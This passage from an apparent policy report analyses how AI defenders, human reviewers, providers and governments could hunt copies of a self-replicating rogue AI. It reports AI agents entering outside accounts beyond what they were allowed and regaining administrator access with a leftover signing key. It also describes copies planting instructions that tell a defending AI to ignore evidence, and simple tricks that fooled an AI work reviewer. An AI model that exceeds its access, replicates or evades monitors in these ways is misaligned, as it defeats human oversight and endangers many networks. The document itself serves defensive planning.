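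Quiet copies would probably also have taken longer to find than this attack, which produced thousands of actions a day. OpenAI's agents used some outside accounts so lightly that OpenAI discovered this only by reviewing its own records. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said agents had entered four accounts on four other services during the attack, two of them only to read data, and a few more accounts during other tests. Defenders hunting a weight-based replicator would not have such records.

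## Can AI help in the pursuit without standing authority?

AI did much of the investigating after the July attack on Hugging Face, working mostly from the company's own records. AI could do more in a hunt for a replicating system, including removing some of the copies, and still have far less freedom than an autonomous pursuer.

### Four arrangements

The table compares four ways of using AI to hunt copies. The times are rough estimates, because nobody has published a test of these arrangements against a replicating AI.

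| Arrangement | What it can see | What it can do | Time to act on a copy it has found | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposes, people approve each removal | Records that companies hand over | Nothing by itself | 5–20 minutes of review, plus the wait | The queue grows, or reviewers stop checking |
| AI carries out a pre-approved list of actions | Machines named in a temporary permit | Only the listed actions, until the permit expires | Minutes if the case fits the list, hours or days if it needs a new rule | A bad rule repeats one mistake on many machines |
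| Separate AI defenders share findings | One provider's network each, plus what the others report | Whatever the provider may do to its own customers | Minutes inside one network, hours to warn the others | Copies move to providers that don't take part |
| One pursuer works across networks | Any machine it can enter | Enter machines and delete programs as it chooses | Minutes, if it has a way in | One error or one captured credential affects every network |

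Using the pre-approved list requires a reliable way to end the AI's access. To disconnect a cloud account, for example, the AI would request permission from a separate system, which would check that the account meets the approved conditions and issue a credential for that one action, valid for an hour. If the AI could issue or renew credentials itself, it would have standing authority in practice. Leftover credentials are also dangerous, because they can be used to regain access. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents regained administrator access with a signing key that earlier agents had left behind.

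Separate defenders would exchange leads, such as a payment card, the fingerprint of a harness file, or an address that copies of the AI contact. Each provider would run a search when it received a lead from another company, but would decide for itself whether to suspend its own customers.

A single pursuer with access to many companies' networks could follow a copy from one company to the next without waiting for anyone. That access would also make the pursuer worth attacking, because a rogue AI that took control of it could use the pursuer's credentials on all of those networks.

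### Approving a rule instead of each removal

Suppose there are N copies, each starting r new ones a day. Defenders flag f innocent accounts for every copy, and a person needs a hours for each decision. Keeping the number of copies level then takes

H = a(1 + f)rN

hours of review a day. In the hypothetical case of 200 copies, a five-day doubling time means about 28 new copies a day. With nine innocent accounts flagged for each copy and five minutes per decision, H is about 23 hours, or three full-time reviewers. But H doubles every time the number of copies does.

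People could instead approve a rule for a whole class of accounts. For example, a rule might disconnect an account from the network for up to 24 hours if the account receives a model file from a confirmed copy and starts an inference server within ten minutes. Reviewers could test the rule on last month's records to see which customers it would have disconnected. Once they approved it, the permission system would issue a separate permit for each matching account.

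Reviewers would still have to look for mistakes, but they could check a random sample. If they examine 300 disconnections and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This is true whether the rule disconnected 3,000 accounts or 300,000. The sample takes 25 hours to check, so roughly the same three reviewers could audit a rule however many accounts it disconnected.

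An error rate of 1% would still mean 3,000 wrong disconnections out of 300,000. The permit therefore needs a limit on the number of accounts as well as a time limit, perhaps 500 accounts before a person has to renew it. It should also cover only actions that defenders can reverse, such as disconnecting a machine, which stops a copy from spreading and preserves the evidence. Deleting the wrong program might destroy a customer's work.

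Requiring two signals before disconnecting an account can reduce mistakes. The hypothetical detector of cloud copies flagged 95% of the 120 rogue accounts and 1% of the 100,000 legitimate ones. Suppose a second, independent signal appeared in 80% of rogue accounts and 1% of legitimate ones. A rule that required both signals would disconnect about 91 rogue accounts and about ten legitimate ones, instead of the 1,000 legitimate ones that the first signal alone would disconnect. More legitimate accounts would be disconnected if the same innocent behaviour set off both signals. Accounts with only one signal would go to reviewers.

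### The 200 copies under the first three arrangements

If people must approve every removal, ten reviewers spending 20 minutes on each of the roughly 1,100 flagged cloud accounts would need five working days. If an AI assembled the sign-in, billing and network records, each review might take only five minutes, and the team would finish in a little over a day. That is comfortably within the 7.2-day deadline for copies that double every five days. But if the copies doubled every 50 minutes, just holding their number at 200 would take about 140 reviewers working at once.

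A pre-approved rule would disconnect most of the 120 cloud copies within minutes of their detection. It would help less with the 60 home and office devices, because approving their quarantines one by one takes only five hours in total, while finding the devices and getting the owners to clean them takes days. A rule could also cover the 12 copies on resold servers at the bulletproof host if the companies that own those servers had agreed to it.

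Sharing would matter most for the 30 cloud copies that pay their own bills. In the earlier calculation, they lasted 40 days on average, long enough for the cloud population to keep growing. Suppose a discovery at one company led the other companies to half of these copies within three days, while the rest still lasted 40 days on average. The cloud population would then shrink, but take about five months to halve. If sharing exposed three-quarters of these copies, the population would halve in about seven weeks.

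Together with disconnection and police seizure for the six copies on the host's own network, these arrangements could deal with every copy that defenders found except the two in a country that refuses to act.

### Would approval become a formality?

Reviewers who see hundreds of proposals a day may approve them all. Managers can test for this by adding 20 legitimate accounts to each day's 280 proposals. If the reviewers approve disconnecting most of those 20, they are missing too many mistakes, and the company would have to hire more reviewers or let the AI propose fewer removals. Having people approve rules rather than individual removals also helps, because a few experts can spend a day on one rule instead of five minutes on each of hundreds of cases.

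People can also fail by doing nothing, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June when they let the tests continue. To guard against this, the system can disconnect a suspicious machine by default if nobody answers an alert within 30 minutes, and a person can reconnect it later.

These safeguards work only if people have time to understand the rule. If copies double every 50 minutes, defenders need general rules in place before the outbreak, such as limits on large outgoing transfers. General rules would disrupt legitimate customers more than precise ones, but nobody can write a precise rule for a replicator they have never seen.

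### Would copies escape between organisations?

Each company might see too few copies to recognise a pattern and might be slow to share what it knows. OpenAI and Hugging Face took a week to connect the halves of the July attack that each had seen. Companies can reduce this delay without opening their networks to one another. For instance, they could compare encrypted lists of payment cards in a way that reveals only the matches.

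This stops working when copies have nothing in common to match, or when they move to companies outside the group. As with bulletproof hosts, if a tenth of new copies start out of reach, even instant removal everywhere else only lengthens a five-day doubling time to 50 days. If 2% do, it lengthens to 250 days. Recruiting the remaining hosting companies, or persuading upstream networks to disconnect them, could therefore slow the replicator more than faster action at companies already taking part. A pursuer could reach copies at companies outside the group without an agreement, but only where it could break in.

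### Can an adaptive opponent learn the rules?

The Toronto worm chose its attacks according to what it found on each machine. Guan and colleagues contrast this with WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive 2017 worms that relied on a flaw whose patch had been available for months. A replicating AI could similarly study which copies survive and change whatever exposed the others.

The defenders' AI can adapt too, by searching for new patterns and proposing new rules for people to approve. How well this works depends on how much the copies multiply while the defenders wait for a new rule. If a rule takes G days and the copies double every T days, their number grows by a factor of 2^(G/T). Copies that double every five days increase by 15% during a one-day wait, while copies that double every 50 minutes more than double during a one-hour wait.

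Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm for defence, so that it finds and patches flaws. An owner could run such a system inside its own network, where the system could choose how to attack but could not leave. They also recommend isolating parts of a network from one another, which slows a worm however it gets in.

Copies might also deceive the defending AI. They could leave instructions on a machine for the AI to ignore what it finds, or plant false evidence against a competitor's customers. Restricting the AI to a limited list of actions reduces the damage from false evidence, because the worst it can do is disconnect innocent accounts for a day. A deceived pursuer with access to many networks could do far more damage.

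Limited permissions do not help when the AI wrongly clears a copy. METR's David Rein found that simple tricks reliably fooled the AI that reviewed agents' work at Anthropic. Defenders could add a second system that checks bills, network traffic and electricity use but never reads text from the suspected machine. But a copy that behaves like an ordinary paying customer might pass both checks, and a pursuer that relied on the same evidence would miss it too.

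### RAND's rehearsal of a crisis

In 2025, Smith and colleagues ran an exercise to test what American officials might want in such a crisis. Participants played senior National Security Council members meeting to advise the president. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials, were split into four groups that each played for two hours.

At the start of the game, an unexplained cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries had reported similar attacks. A week later in the scenario, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide.

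Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on who was to blame. If China was responsible, they favoured treating the attack as an act of war and moving forces to prevent Chinese action near Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. An American pursuer released during that first week would have broken into foreign machines while officials were still considering whether China was the attacker, and China might have mistaken the intrusions for retaliation.

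Participants also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, none of which requires an autonomous pursuer.

All four groups wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but they doubted that the government could do this. The government would need to know which machines were in use and get help from the companies that made and ran them, including foreign ones. Once they knew about the AI agents, every group also wanted to counterattack, but participants were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

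The exercise shows what informed people asked for, but not whether it would work. In the scenario, the agents had spread around the world before anyone identified them, and many participants thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. They put more hope in preparation, including a detailed response plan and rules of engagement for this kind of threat.

### Who declares an emergency?

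In the RAND Europe report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies also had no shared view of which warning signs mattered. Detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

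OpenAI's response to its own alerts a year later illustrated the problem. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, escalation procedures that developers regularly practise, and better information sharing, including about who is using large amounts of computing power. They also want governments to consider requiring incident reports. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, so prompt reporting matters as much as the tools for removal.

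### The US–China incident channel

China and the United States have tried to arrange emergency contacts about AI before. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Chinese officials at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Interest revived in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

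In September, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House announcement did not define an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. He adds that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts.

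Public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

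AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the US Treasury secretary's statement that the two leaders agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement as covering major military actions, so it might rule out a military pursuer that chose foreign targets by itself, if the two governments counted breaking into servers as a major action.

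Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a narrow, voluntary channel that officials use routinely, so that it works in an emergency. The channel would cover loss of control and accidental effects across borders, but leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. Participants in RAND's exercise spent the first week not knowing which kind of incident they faced, which suggests that this division would be hard to apply. The channel would be most useful if either side could send an alert before it knew the cause.

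An alert also has to reach someone who can act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to set thresholds and authorise further steps, the leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process". If the country refusing to act in the hypothetical case were China or the United States, the channel could carry a request to remove the two sheltered copies but could not make that government agree.

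### Powers to arrange in advance

Some countries already have some of the necessary powers, and companies could create others by contract. Each power would allow a particular action against the 200 copies.

| Power or agreement | What it would allow | Copies affected |
|---|---|---|
| Customer terms that permit short automatic suspensions, with quick appeals and compensation | Cloud companies disconnect accounts under an approved rule | 120 in the cloud |
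| Legal protection for sharing limited customer records during an outbreak | Companies match payment details and contacts | Mainly the 30 that pay for cloud accounts |
| Authority for internet providers to quarantine infected customers | Providers isolate a device before its owner responds | 60 on home and office devices |
| Court orders that cover a described class of machines and have an end date | Police remove copies when owners do not respond | Some of the same 60 |
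| Agreements with hosting companies and upstream networks on what evidence is enough | Companies switch off resold servers or disconnect a host | 18 at the bulletproof host |
| Advance consent between governments to specific actions | Police abroad act without a new treaty request each time | Copies in participating countries |
| A named official who can authorise a single foreign operation | Leaders decide quickly whether to act against known servers | The two sheltered copies |

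Court orders would be the easiest to model on past practice, since the PlugX warrants combined a fixed removal command with an expiry date. Sharing customer records may be harder, because companies would need to know which data they could disclose, who could search it and when they had to delete it. Unless these rules were set in advance, lawyers might have to work them out during the outbreak. If that took 30 days and nobody removed any copies during that time, 200 copies doubling every five days would become 12,800.
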